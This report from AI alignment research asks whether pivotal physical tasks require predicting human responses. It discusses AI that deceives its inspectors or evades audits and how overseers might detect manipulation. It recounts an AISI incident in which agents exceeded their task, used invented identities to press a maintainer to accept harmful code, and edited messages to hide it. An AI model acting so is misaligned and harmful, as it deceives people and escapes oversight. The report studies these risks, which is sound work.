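# Whether physical pivotal tasks such as Mars missions or disabling computing hardware require predicting human responses

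## What is a pivotal task, and what counts as predicting human responses?

In writing about AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that greatly changes the world's long-term prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the term out of concern about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. He and others expect that someone will eventually build one, and that it will by default pursue goals that are disastrous for people, because nobody yet knows how to give it better ones. Researchers call this unsolved problem the alignment problem. A developer cannot remove the danger just by being careful, since a less careful developer may come along a year later. The pivotal act is whatever the careful developer does, probably with the help of a limited AI, to change that situation.

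Several of the proposed pivotal acts are physical tasks, in which the developer's AI would build a new kind of machine or disable computing hardware. The stated goal would be a physical change rather than a change in opinion or law. Some people therefore hope that the AI could be a superb engineer that knows very little about people, which might make it safer. But governments, firms and individuals could obstruct, seize or copy the work, repair the damage, or retaliate. The question of whether anyone has to predict those responses has several meanings, so two people who disagree about it may be answering different questions.

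### What makes an act pivotal

In 2015, Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act in *Pivotal act*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". The term "pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as rescues, which left researchers without a precise word for the good events alone. Since late 2021, they have used it for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

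The list of candidates is short. One is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are plainly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. The rest are tasks for a limited AI. It could upload people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, at speeds closer to an AI's own. It could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily. Or it could design or deploy nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) that lets its operators directly achieve one of the other items.

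In Yudkowsky's uploading example, an AI builds a device for scanning and running human brains. Its operators use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so the researchers experience about 27 years for each day outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the upload does not save the world by itself. But it changes what winning depends on, because the researchers are no longer racing everyone else at equal speed and have practically unlimited time to check their work.

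Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify as pivotal acts. A cure for cancer would be a great good, but it would not change the race to build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky is suspicious of arguments that rely on an achievement contributing to something that many other things also contribute to. New mathematics may help alignment research slightly, for example, but so may many other things. The fifty uploads, by contrast, would be the only uploads in existence. Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term because people will be tempted to stretch the definition to fit their favourite projects.

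He also illustrates the idea with a deck of cards that holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. Removing an ordinary card or dealing one per cent more slowly makes no important difference. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, while one that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. Borderline cases include a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

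Delay is harder to classify, and whether disabling hardware is a pivotal task depends on whether delay counts as one. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people were stretching the term to cover anything that holds back advanced AI for a few years or decades. One commenter replied that delay can count if it comes with a second step. On this view, six years is enough for someone whose plan will succeed if humanity survives those six years. Without such a plan, they must be able to extend the delay for as long as the alignment work takes. Another commenter's default was a ten-year delay spent solving the alignment problem.

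Many people understand the phrase more narrowly. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a critic of the idea describes acquaintances who believe the best or only way to reduce the risk is for one team with a safe AI to shut down all other such projects by force, even if without violence. Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, objects that readers confuse the concept with using AI to take over the world. The list above partly supports him, since enhancing intelligence or uploading researchers need not interfere with anyone else's project.

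People also disagree about whether to think in terms of single acts. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the same critic proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the change through many separate acts, which would require more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. A participant in the discussion of Raemon's post made a similar point about nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe through many interventions and layers of defence, seldom through one strong measure. The other side replied that advanced AI has causal dynamics of its own, and that no smooth process leads to a good future without some major deliberate step. This report does not need to settle the dispute. A change made by many institutions consists largely of people agreeing to things, so nobody would expect to plan it without a view of how people behave. A single physical act might seem possible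 to plan without one.

### Physical tasks and an AI that knows little about people

Yudkowsky treats the choice of pivotal act as the central question about limited AI. He asks for an act such that an AI that could do it, but not certain other things, would be much safer to build. Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both perfectly safe, but neither helps.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* discusses one of the few open candidates. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. The builders of a behaviourist genie keep it from modelling minds in more detail than some permitted class of models allows. This is meant to make it safer, partly because an AI with a poor understanding of its programmers would find it hard to manipulate them. Such an AI could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology, which, according to the article,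 would be enough for some important classes of pivotal achievement. Yudkowsky's example is the fifty uploaded researchers, for which the AI might build the scanning device without simulating whole human brains as test cases.

A Mars mission is a good test of the underlying idea, even though it is not on the list of pivotal acts and a landing alone would not change the race on Earth. It is a very large physical task, and Mars has no inhabitants who could object to it.

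### Four questions inside one

"Human responses" here means what governments, firms and individuals do because of the task: obstruct, seize, copy, repair, rebuild, retaliate, comply or help. Many facts about people are not responses in this sense, such as a port's opening hours, which a planner can look up. Even with this definition, the question "does the task require predicting human responses?" leaves four things unsettled.

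One question is who does the predicting. Even an AI without any model of people will have operators, who direct it and decide whether to carry out its plans. They know a good deal about their neighbours and their government, so a plan can depend on a forecast that the AI never makes. The Arbital article on behaviourist genies describes an intermediate case, in which the AI has a richer model of some of its programmers' intentions, but not one good enough to manipulate them. Such an AI would partly understand what its operators meant but could hardly predict what a foreign ministry would do.

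The stage of the task also matters. Design is working out how to do the task, deployment is doing it in the world, and the aftermath is keeping the result in place. Someone can finish the design without knowing how to handle the other two stages. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) suppose that an AI has solved a task such as atomically precise manufacturing (building things with every atom in its intended place). They don't find it obvious how anyone would use the solution to produce a better future.

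Predictions about people vary in detail. Predicting that someone will object takes no psychology. Predicting a state's likely policy takes more detail, which an analyst might draw from the state's laws, alliances and past conduct. Predicting how a particular minister will take bad news takes a still more detailed model, one of that person's psychology. A behaviourist genie has a permitted class of models, so its builders have to choose how much detail to allow. The choice is awkward because human behaviour affects so much else. One version of the design in the Arbital article requires a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human, including attempts to model anything that humans partly affect. Read strictly, that covers a forecast of next year's steel price. Kumar and Garrabrant also define human models broadly, including both models of what people value and models that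 imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour.

Finally, success can be defined by one of three standards. The least demanding requires only the physical effect, such as a craft landing, a device working or a chip being disabled. A stricter standard requires the effect to last, which for a pivotal act means as long as the next step requires, whether that is six years or an open-ended period. The strictest requires a lasting effect without serious harm. Yudkowsky's list includes a version of the strictest standard, since the way he hopes to prevent hostile superintelligences is temporary and causes "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage".

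### A bridge and a blocked road

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A regional government wants to build a road bridge over a river. Cranes and steel can reach the site only by a road through a village, and some villagers dislike the project enough that they may block the road. The government has an AI with knowledge of structural engineering, soils and rivers, but almost none of people.

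The AI can design a sound bridge without predicting human responses. It needs the width of the river, the strength of the bed, the highest flood on record and the weight of traffic the deck must bear. The traffic figure reflects human behaviour, but the engineers take it from a design code and give it to the AI as a number.

The AI's drawings don't depend on how people respond to the project, but getting it built may require predicting their responses. If the villagers sit down in the road, the steel won't arrive. The operators may need only a rough prediction, which they can make themselves, that someone might block the road. They can then bring the steel by barge. If the river is too shallow for barges, they need to know more, such as whether the regional police will clear the road and whether a court will stop them. If the project depends on one farmer who owns the last field before the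 bank, they need to predict how that particular farmer will react.

By the least demanding standard, the project succeeds once the bridge is built, whatever happens next. If success means that lorries are still crossing in twenty years, somebody has to consider whether the village will tolerate them, or whether a new council elected on the grievance will close the approach road. If it also means that nobody gets hurt, the plan has to cover from the beginning how the police will clear the road in the first week. The bridge and the AI are the same in each case, but the two stricter standards require predicting human responses.

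The bridge varies in two ways that a table can hold, the stage of the work and the standard of success. The other two distinctions, who predicts and in what detail, then describe what goes into each cell. A cell might read "nobody", or "the operators, coarsely", or "the AI, down to individuals". The standards are cumulative, because an effect cannot last unless somebody first achieves it, and a need for prediction in one column therefore carries over to the columns on its right. The lower left cell is empty by definition. For a Mars mission, for nanotechnology or for the disabling of hardware, the questions to put are these:

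| Stage | Physical effect | Lasting effect | Lasting effect without serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Are physics and engineering enough to work out how to do it? | Must the design allow for people who will copy, counter or repair around it? | Must the design allow for how people will use it, misuse it or come into contact with it? |
| Deployment | Can anyone stop or seize the work before it is complete? | Does the way of doing it affect how hard people later try to undo it? | Whom might the work hurt, or the attempts to stop it? |
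| Aftermath | None: the effect already exists | Who might repair, rebuild or take over, and how soon? | Who might retaliate, and against whom? |

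## Why build an AI that does not model people, and can it be done?

An AI that knows engineering but not people may be easier to trust. The operators of a powerful AI can check its plans only with their own judgement, and an AI that understands that judgement well can produce bad plans that pass the check. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this their main argument in 2019, when they asked researchers to put more effort into AI that works without human models. They did not consider the case decisive, and they expected such an AI to be hard to build.

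### An AI that knows what its inspectors approve of

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its operators are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an imaginary city, then on data from a much stranger one. Each time, the AI returns a sensible-looking network with supporting figures and arguments. The operators must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

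An AI that knows only about transport and has no model of people has little means of making a bad design attractive to its operators, so a design that looks good to them is probably good. If the AI does model people, a design may look good because the AI has learned what the operators approve of. Their approval usually matches the design's quality, but they can't tell when it doesn't, because approval is their only measure of quality.

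The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that half of an AI's designs are good and that the operators pass 90 per cent of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about people, most of its bad designs have visible faults, and the operators pass only 10 per cent of them. Of the designs that pass, 90 per cent are good. Now suppose that the AI knows which faults the operators tend to miss, so that 80 per cent of its bad designs pass. Even if the operators inspect just as carefully, only 53 per cent of the designs that pass are then good, barely more than the 50 per cent that were good before inspection.

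Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit. They compare it to an exam, which is a worse measure of what students know if they have studied past papers rather than the subject.

Keeping models of people out of the AI does not entirely remove the problem. Operators who find a flaw in a design will adjust the AI and run it again until they can't find one. Some versions will pass only because their designs' flaws are harder to see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection for hidden flaws weaker than in an AI that models its operators, because it acts only once per round of debugging, while an AI with such a model can test every candidate design against the operators' likely reaction.

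A model of people would also help an AI do things its operators never wanted. An AI trying to break into a secure system, hide its activity or persuade its overseers would have to guess what people would overlook and how they would respond. A good psychological model makes those guesses much easier.

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect the builders of the first powerful AI to make ordinary programming mistakes, even if they have a sound theory of safety. They imagine an AI that pursues some objective without limit and has a minus sign where a plus sign should be. If the objective is about puzzles, the AI does something pointless and perhaps dangerous, but if it is about human values, the AI works towards whatever people most want to avoid. Even if the sign is right, outsiders can threaten people to influence an AI that cares about them and has poor security.

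Finally, predicting a person in great detail might mean simulating something close to a person. If that simulation can feel pain, the AI could harm it just by working out how someone would take bad news. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime".

These dangers require different amounts of knowledge about people. Only a very detailed model of a mind could contain someone who suffers, but an AI would need only a short list of the faults that inspectors usually miss to defeat an audit. An AI with only coarse models of people might therefore never simulate a suffering person and still be able to fool its operators.

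Avoiding human models also has drawbacks. Someone has to specify a useful task without referring to human wishes, and such specifications usually leave out something people care about. This is hard for the transport system, whose purpose is to take people where they want to go. Copying some human ways of thinking may also be the best way to make an AI perform well. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that builders should model people either very well or not at all, which means choosing early in the design.

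### Why overseers might prefer an AI that thinks only about physics

By 2021, Garrabrant thought the best reason to avoid human models was one the original post had left out, involving overseers who can look inside an AI and see, at least roughly, what kind of thing it is thinking about. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, they might learn to tell very advanced thinking about physics from thinking about people. But he had no hope that they could tell whether an AI was thinking about people to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons.

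In the invented example, if an AI's only job is to design the bridge, its overseers can treat any sign that it is thinking about the villagers as an alarm and switch the AI off. But if it also has to persuade the village to accept the bridge, it must think about what the villagers fear, whom they trust and what they know. An honest explanation and a deceptive one both draw on those facts, so the alarm would go off in either case. Garrabrant worries that nobody could see the change if an AI with a model of people started manipulating them, though his argument doesn't assume that it will suddenly do so.

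Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that overseeing an AI is harder when its work comes close to manipulation, though he was much more optimistic that overseers could manage. He disagreed about where human models come from. He proposed rating the extent to which a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that the rating depends mainly on the task its builders want it to do and less on the training method. In iterated amplification, for example, people use AI assistants to answer harder questions than they could alone, then train a new AI on the results. Shah argued that this method could produce an extremely capable physics system that knows little about people, even though people supply the training signal.

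Garrabrant replied that these methods have people judge how the system reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right, and that those judgements carry a lot of information about the people who make them. Shah agreed, and said afterwards that he had not appreciated this before. Whether a physics answer is right does not depend on what anyone thinks of it, so feedback on results alone need not reveal much about people, but feedback on the reasoning does. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted inventing, but add perhaps 1 per cent to a sales or marketing system, which would already contain a lot of it.

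Dropping the feedback on reasoning creates another danger, because a system that learns to reason only by getting results may reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant accepted this, and said the two approaches carry such different kinds of risk that he could not confidently rank them. Shah thought avoiding human models would be safer for a system somewhat more capable than people, since it would have to understand its operators to plan to betray them. For a far more capable system, he feared this approach more. If such a system had goals, it would have reason to seek resources and so to learn about the people who control them, and it could learn very quickly.

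Garrabrant gave a small but not negligible chance that anyone could save the world with systems that don't model people. Shah, who also argues that any such plan must account for society's reaction, was only slightly more pessimistic. But he thought the usual approach, in which people give feedback throughout, was more than a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach, so he thought even one with a small chance of success was worth studying.

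### The behaviourist genie in detail

Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie is an attempt to describe what an AI with limited knowledge of minds would need. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who thought it disreputable to discuss the inner workings of a mind. The Arbital article links the restriction to four dangers. Kumar and Garrabrant describe two of them, manipulation of the programmers and simulated people who suffer. The other two are that the AI might model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, and that it might improve itself beyond its builders' control. The restriction could slow self-improvement because it limits the AI's understanding of its own mind as well as of human ones.

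The Arbital article describes two ways to build such a genie. The first design may allow the AI to modify itself, but it is a clean design that detects when a problem is turning into one about minds and sends that problem to a special set of permitted models. The second does not improve itself and uses only known algorithms. Its builders choose its abilities one by one and never give it much ability to model people.

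The first design needs several things that nobody has. One is what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test must have no loopholes, yet approve enough harmless computations for the AI to function. The builders also need a class of human models that they know to be safe. These safeguards must remain in place when the AI rewrites its own code.

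The second design replaces some of this machinery with human supervision. Monitors must approve each new subject before the AI studies it, and they never approve the manipulation of programmers. The weakness is the workload, because in a world full of people the AI could easily try to set up a new model of some human matter every second, and somebody would have to check each one. Yudkowsky does not claim that either design would be sufficient. The builders would still have to solve most of the other problems of making an AI that carries out limited tasks and accepts correction.

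Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, doubted in a comment on the Arbital article that work on an AI that does not model people was worth anyone's time yet. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they might if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the whole world or a group that had taken it over was very well coordinated. Christiano also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine builders who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. If thinking about people were enough to make it dangerous, he would take that as a sign of a deep flaw in the design, which would probably cause trouble in some other way.

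Garrabrant's argument about oversight is a partial answer to the second doubt. A ban on modelling people might let overseers notice that an AI was badly designed while they could still act, though it would not repair the AI. The first doubt looks stronger now than when Christiano wrote it, because the developers of the most capable systems have taken the opposite approach and trained them on enormous amounts of human text.

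### Science systems that never read about people

Narrow science systems show that an AI can do some difficult technical work with very little knowledge of people. Garrabrant wanted to know whether an AI could do superhuman science without human models. Shah thought it almost certainly could, and gave AlphaFold as an example. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and nobody had to teach it how people behave. Programs that learn the board game Go entirely by playing against themselves rely even less on knowledge from people.

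But each of these systems answers only one type of question, and a pivotal task might require an AI that can handle many types. Shah would have bet against producing a general scientific reasoner in the same way, because it would have to discover how to reason by something like evolution, when human writing already contains countless examples of reasoning. Garrabrant suggested that builders might turn engineering problems into mathematical ones for a system to practise on, but he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

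Even purely technical data can contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) warned of these "implicit human models", pointing out that a set of puzzles reveals something about its designer. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) reports an example from medicinal chemistry, where researchers use machine learning to predict which molecules will act on which proteins. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

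Blevins and Quigley linked molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of published experiments, to the scientists who wrote the papers. They then trained a program to guess which of 1,815 scientists was linked to a molecule from its structure alone. The test molecules had different core skeletons from the training molecules. The program's first five guesses included the right scientist 60 per cent of the time. Guessing by how often each name appears in the data would have succeeded about 0.15 per cent of the time.

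Next they trained a second program to predict whether a molecule would act on a given protein. It was given a label for the protein and the first program's predictions about the scientist, but not the molecule's structure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652. A similar program that was given the structure scored 0.656. Chemists have favourite targets and ways of building molecules, so knowing who probably made a molecule is a good clue to what it does.

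Neither score is high, and Blevins and Quigley showed that the guesses about the scientist preserve much of the information about the structure. Knowing a chemist's preferred scaffolds would also not help an AI deceive that chemist. But the program's knowledge of chemists' habits is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense, and the program learned it from a database that contains no prose. A rule against modelling anything people have affected would therefore exclude much of the data in chemistry. Builders could more realistically aim to keep an AI's models of people coarse, as in a behaviourist genie.

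### What the strongest systems of 2026 know about people

A language model learns by predicting human writing, which is largely about people and full of their attempts to persuade, entertain and bargain with one another. The strongest general systems of 2026 are built on language models, so their training gives them a great deal of knowledge that the builders of a behaviourist genie would want to withhold. Recent experiments partly show what these systems can do with that knowledge.

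*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

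The AI moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, professional canvassers did no better against it.

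The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

How the AI won matters for the question of human models. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their own conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. The researchers then slowed the AI to the debaters' typing speed and limited its messages to about the same length as theirs, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, the AI had written 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters,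 before coaching, had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and their accuracy mattered less.

So the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the volume of information it supplies, with no sign that it depends on unusual insight into the listener. This weakens the hope that an AI ignorant of psychology would be harmless. An AI with only a coarse idea of its listeners might still persuade them by giving them many plausible facts, provided it can hold a conversation. But the AI in these experiments was told to persuade by supplying information, so the results don't show how well it could persuade by exploiting a particular person's weaknesses.

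The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, whereas operators who work with an AI every day would have many more conversations with it and perhaps be more suspicious.

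In those experiments the researchers told the AI to persuade. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which nobody had asked the AI to do anything like that. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents built on seven models had to solve a technical challenge. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

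In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

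AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as they usually did in such tests. They had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. They can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

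The exercise does cast doubt on Shah's claim that the task largely determines how much a system models people. Its goal was technical, but the agent drew on its existing knowledge of people when the direct route proved hard. Shah's claim could still hold if "the task" means everything the builders trained the system to do, since that included predicting human writing. But then operators can't stop a general system from modeling people by giving it a physics problem. They would need a system whose training also kept it from learning about people.

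### Whether builders can take the knowledge out again

One could train a general system in the ordinary way and then delete what it knows about people. Researchers call this unlearning, and so far it has worked badly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that at most a few hundred steps of further training have consistently undone the existing methods. The usual explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place and only blocks access to it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, add that models do not store each ability in a separate part that could be removed.

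Filtering, which removes the unwanted subject from the text before training, works better. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) after removing documents about certain hazardous areas of biology. Their stricter filter took out about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models treated with the best unlearning methods.

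Rathi and Radford used a finer filter, which removes individual words and fragments of words instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did no better than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for using it on much larger ones.

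Besides filtering out text on an unwanted subject, builders can train the model to be worse at predicting it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did both with medical text. Bringing a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

None of these methods makes the loss permanent. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained only on protein sequences. Filtering out one group of proteins made the models worse at handling that group, and the effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford also found. But modest further training on the missing sequences restored the ability, even in the largest model.

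All four studies tested whether someone could deliberately restore the knowledge. The operators of an AI built for a physical task would presumably not try to, but the AI might pick up the knowledge in the course of its work. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the knowledge removed from their training data when it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool. An AI that reads its operators' messages, supplier contracts and planning objections receives a steady supply of information about people, and it can use that information without retraining.

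A capable system may also learn about people from small amounts of text that remain in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French because a few of its English training documents happened to contain a French phrase. A filter for knowledge about people would have to remove much more than stray phrases, since novels, news reports, legal codes and the comments in computer programs all contain some view of what people want, believe or do. Medical text is a recognisable category, and removing it leaves plenty to learn from, but a filter strict enough to remove everything about people would leave very little human writing.

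Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are also hard to separate inside a model. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identifies a tiny set of parameters that some language models depend on for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and believe. Altering as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters significantly changed its performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but also damaged its understanding of language. This fits the idea that to read well, a system must be able to guess what a writer has in mind. It is weak evidence for a general law, though, because crude damage can impair two abilities that a more careful method could separate.

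None of these studies tried to produce a general system that knows nothing about people, and the closest successes involve specialist subjects in fairly small models. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested instead training a system in a computer-generated world, without any human text or video. That system would face the difficulty Shah raised about learning to reason from nothing. Nobody has yet shown how to build an AI that knows little about people but can do a wide range of technical work.

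### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero is working on a design called the Scientist AI, which would model people and rely on other means for safety. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, want it to explain everything we observe, from the motion of particles to the behaviour of humans and other AIs, so it would study people as well as nature, despite what its name might suggest. One of its intended uses is to judge whether another AI's action would harm people, which it could hardly do without a model of them.

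The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals. Its core estimates how probable a statement is, and its training never rewards an estimate for its effects on the world. The builders also label the training text by source, so that the system learns that someone made a claim without having to accept it as true. This is meant to let it learn from human writing how people pursue their goals without acquiring goals of its own.

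If the design works, it would address Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits in a way they did not consider. An AI that knows exactly which faults its inspectors miss does not threaten an audit if nothing in it favours passing. The other worries remain to varying degrees. A sufficiently detailed prediction of a person might still be a simulated person, and an overseer could no longer treat thinking about people as a warning sign. The design also depends on getting accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a different prediction from the one it gives, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

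The knowledge would also be accessible. Fornasiere and colleagues expect to restrict access to the full system. For the public version, they propose to forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position, and to have a second copy of the system screen out such requests. The people who control the full version would not face these restrictions and could ask it how a government was likely to respond to their plans.

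## Why might any world-changing plan have to anticipate reactions?

An AI that knows little about people cannot tell its operators how a government would probably respond to their plans. In a 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Rohin Shah argued that this would make it very hard to change the world with such an AI. The AI would have to help carry out a decisive plan without considering how society would respond to its actions. That seemed to leave only plans that people devise themselves, with the AI contributing a narrow "superpower" such as a powerful new technology. Shah expected this approach to be particularly difficult, though he admitted he had no strong argument for that beyond intuition.

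Spelled out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A pivotal task gives other people reasons to respond, and some of them will be able to.
2. Their responses could stop the task, undo it or turn it into a disaster.
3. Somebody therefore has to anticipate those responses before acting.
4. The operators cannot do this alone, so the AI has to do at least part of it.

If all four hold, an AI without human models cannot complete a pivotal task. Shah made a weaker claim, because he allowed for plans that people devise.

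### What an AI loses by not knowing what people want

Shah starts with what makes an AI useful. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and its operators want only a few of them. Shah measures the AI's information about their wishes in bits. Each bit halves the number of behaviours still open to it, so picking one behaviour out of N takes log₂ N bits.

Suppose the regional government that wants a bridge has an AI that can choose among 1,024 plans for bringing the steel to the site (the numbers are invented). Singling out one plan takes ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The weight of the girders, the width of the road and the reach of the cranes supply seven bits, which leaves eight plans. All eight work equally well as engineering, but they differ in whether the lorries run at night, pass the school or cross a farmer's field. An AI with no idea what people want can only guess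 among them, so it has a one-in-eight chance of picking the plan the government would have chosen.

The AI also has to interpret each bit correctly. An instruction to prefer plans with little impact might be worth one bit, enough to rule out half of the 1,024 plans. An AI that treated it as worth all ten bits would rule out every plan except doing nothing. Shah worried about this with impact measures, rules that penalise an AI for its side effects.

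On this view, the most useful AI is the one that gathers and correctly interprets the most information about what people want. But such an AI understands people well, so builders who keep an AI ignorant of people also limit how well it can do some kinds of work. Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant of the time, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. He thought tools that work from a formal specification might be an exception, though he expected those to reach a limit too.

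The limit may not matter much for physical tasks. The government can supply the three missing bits by answering three yes-or-no questions. Nobody could write out all the questions that a city's transport system raises, but most requirements for a machine concern strength, heat and size, which engineers are used to writing down.

The bits in Shah's argument also describe only what the AI's operators want. An AI with all ten bits could still send the lorries into a roadblock, because it can't infer what the villagers will do from what the government wants. The information argument therefore gives a reason to expect less from an AI without human models, but doesn't show that a plan must anticipate reactions.

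Shah argued that if an AI without human models is less useful, other developers will build the more useful kind. He saw two ways to avoid this. Countries could agree not to build it, or one developer could get far ahead in a sudden leap and use its AI for a pivotal act. After a successful act, that developer could solve the remaining safety problems at leisure, so today's research on avoiding human models would matter mainly before the act. The AI would therefore have to help with the act while everyone else could still respond. Shah thought this whole scenario particularly unlikely. He also described the act as one in which the operators and their AI take over the world, which is more than a pivotal act requires.

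### Would people respond?

A pivotal act changes everybody's prospects by definition, so some people, who may not have asked for it, will almost certainly want to respond. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team commented anonymously on Yudkowsky's list of arguments that advanced AI will probably be fatal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. One respondent expected a tiny group to want a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of the world would prefer many systems, each more limited. This is one researcher's guess about public opinion, but a team planning to act on the world's behalf would have to take it seriously.

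People can also respond before the act begins. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* favours change by many institutions partly because of how laboratories and militaries would treat each other if a single laboratory planned to act alone. Such a laboratory may alarm a defence ministry long before it has a working machine.

Whether people could respond in time depends on the task, but the assumption that they could is safer before a technology works than after. To run Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers, for example, the operators would first have to obtain the computers, build the scanner and find volunteers, all at ordinary speed, and a government could cut off the electricity during those months. Once the uploads were running, the researchers would have more than 800 subjective years to work if a government took a month to decide what to do about them.

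### Could their response defeat the plan?

Arguing against Shah in a 2021 discussion, Garrabrant defended three linked claims: builders may be able to make a general AI that only solves physics problems, such an AI may be safer than one that models people, and a physics-only AI may be enough to save the world. Garrabrant gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but thought all three together were still probable enough to deserve a lot of attention.

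Garrabrant put no figures on the three claims, but some invented ones show how modest the combined claim is. If the first has a probability of 50 per cent, the second 60 per cent given the first, and the third 5 per cent given both, the probability of all three is 1.5 per cent. That chance might justify research, but it would be a poor basis for a plan. Garrabrant did not claim to have a plan. He saw his work as science and wanted other people to make the plans.

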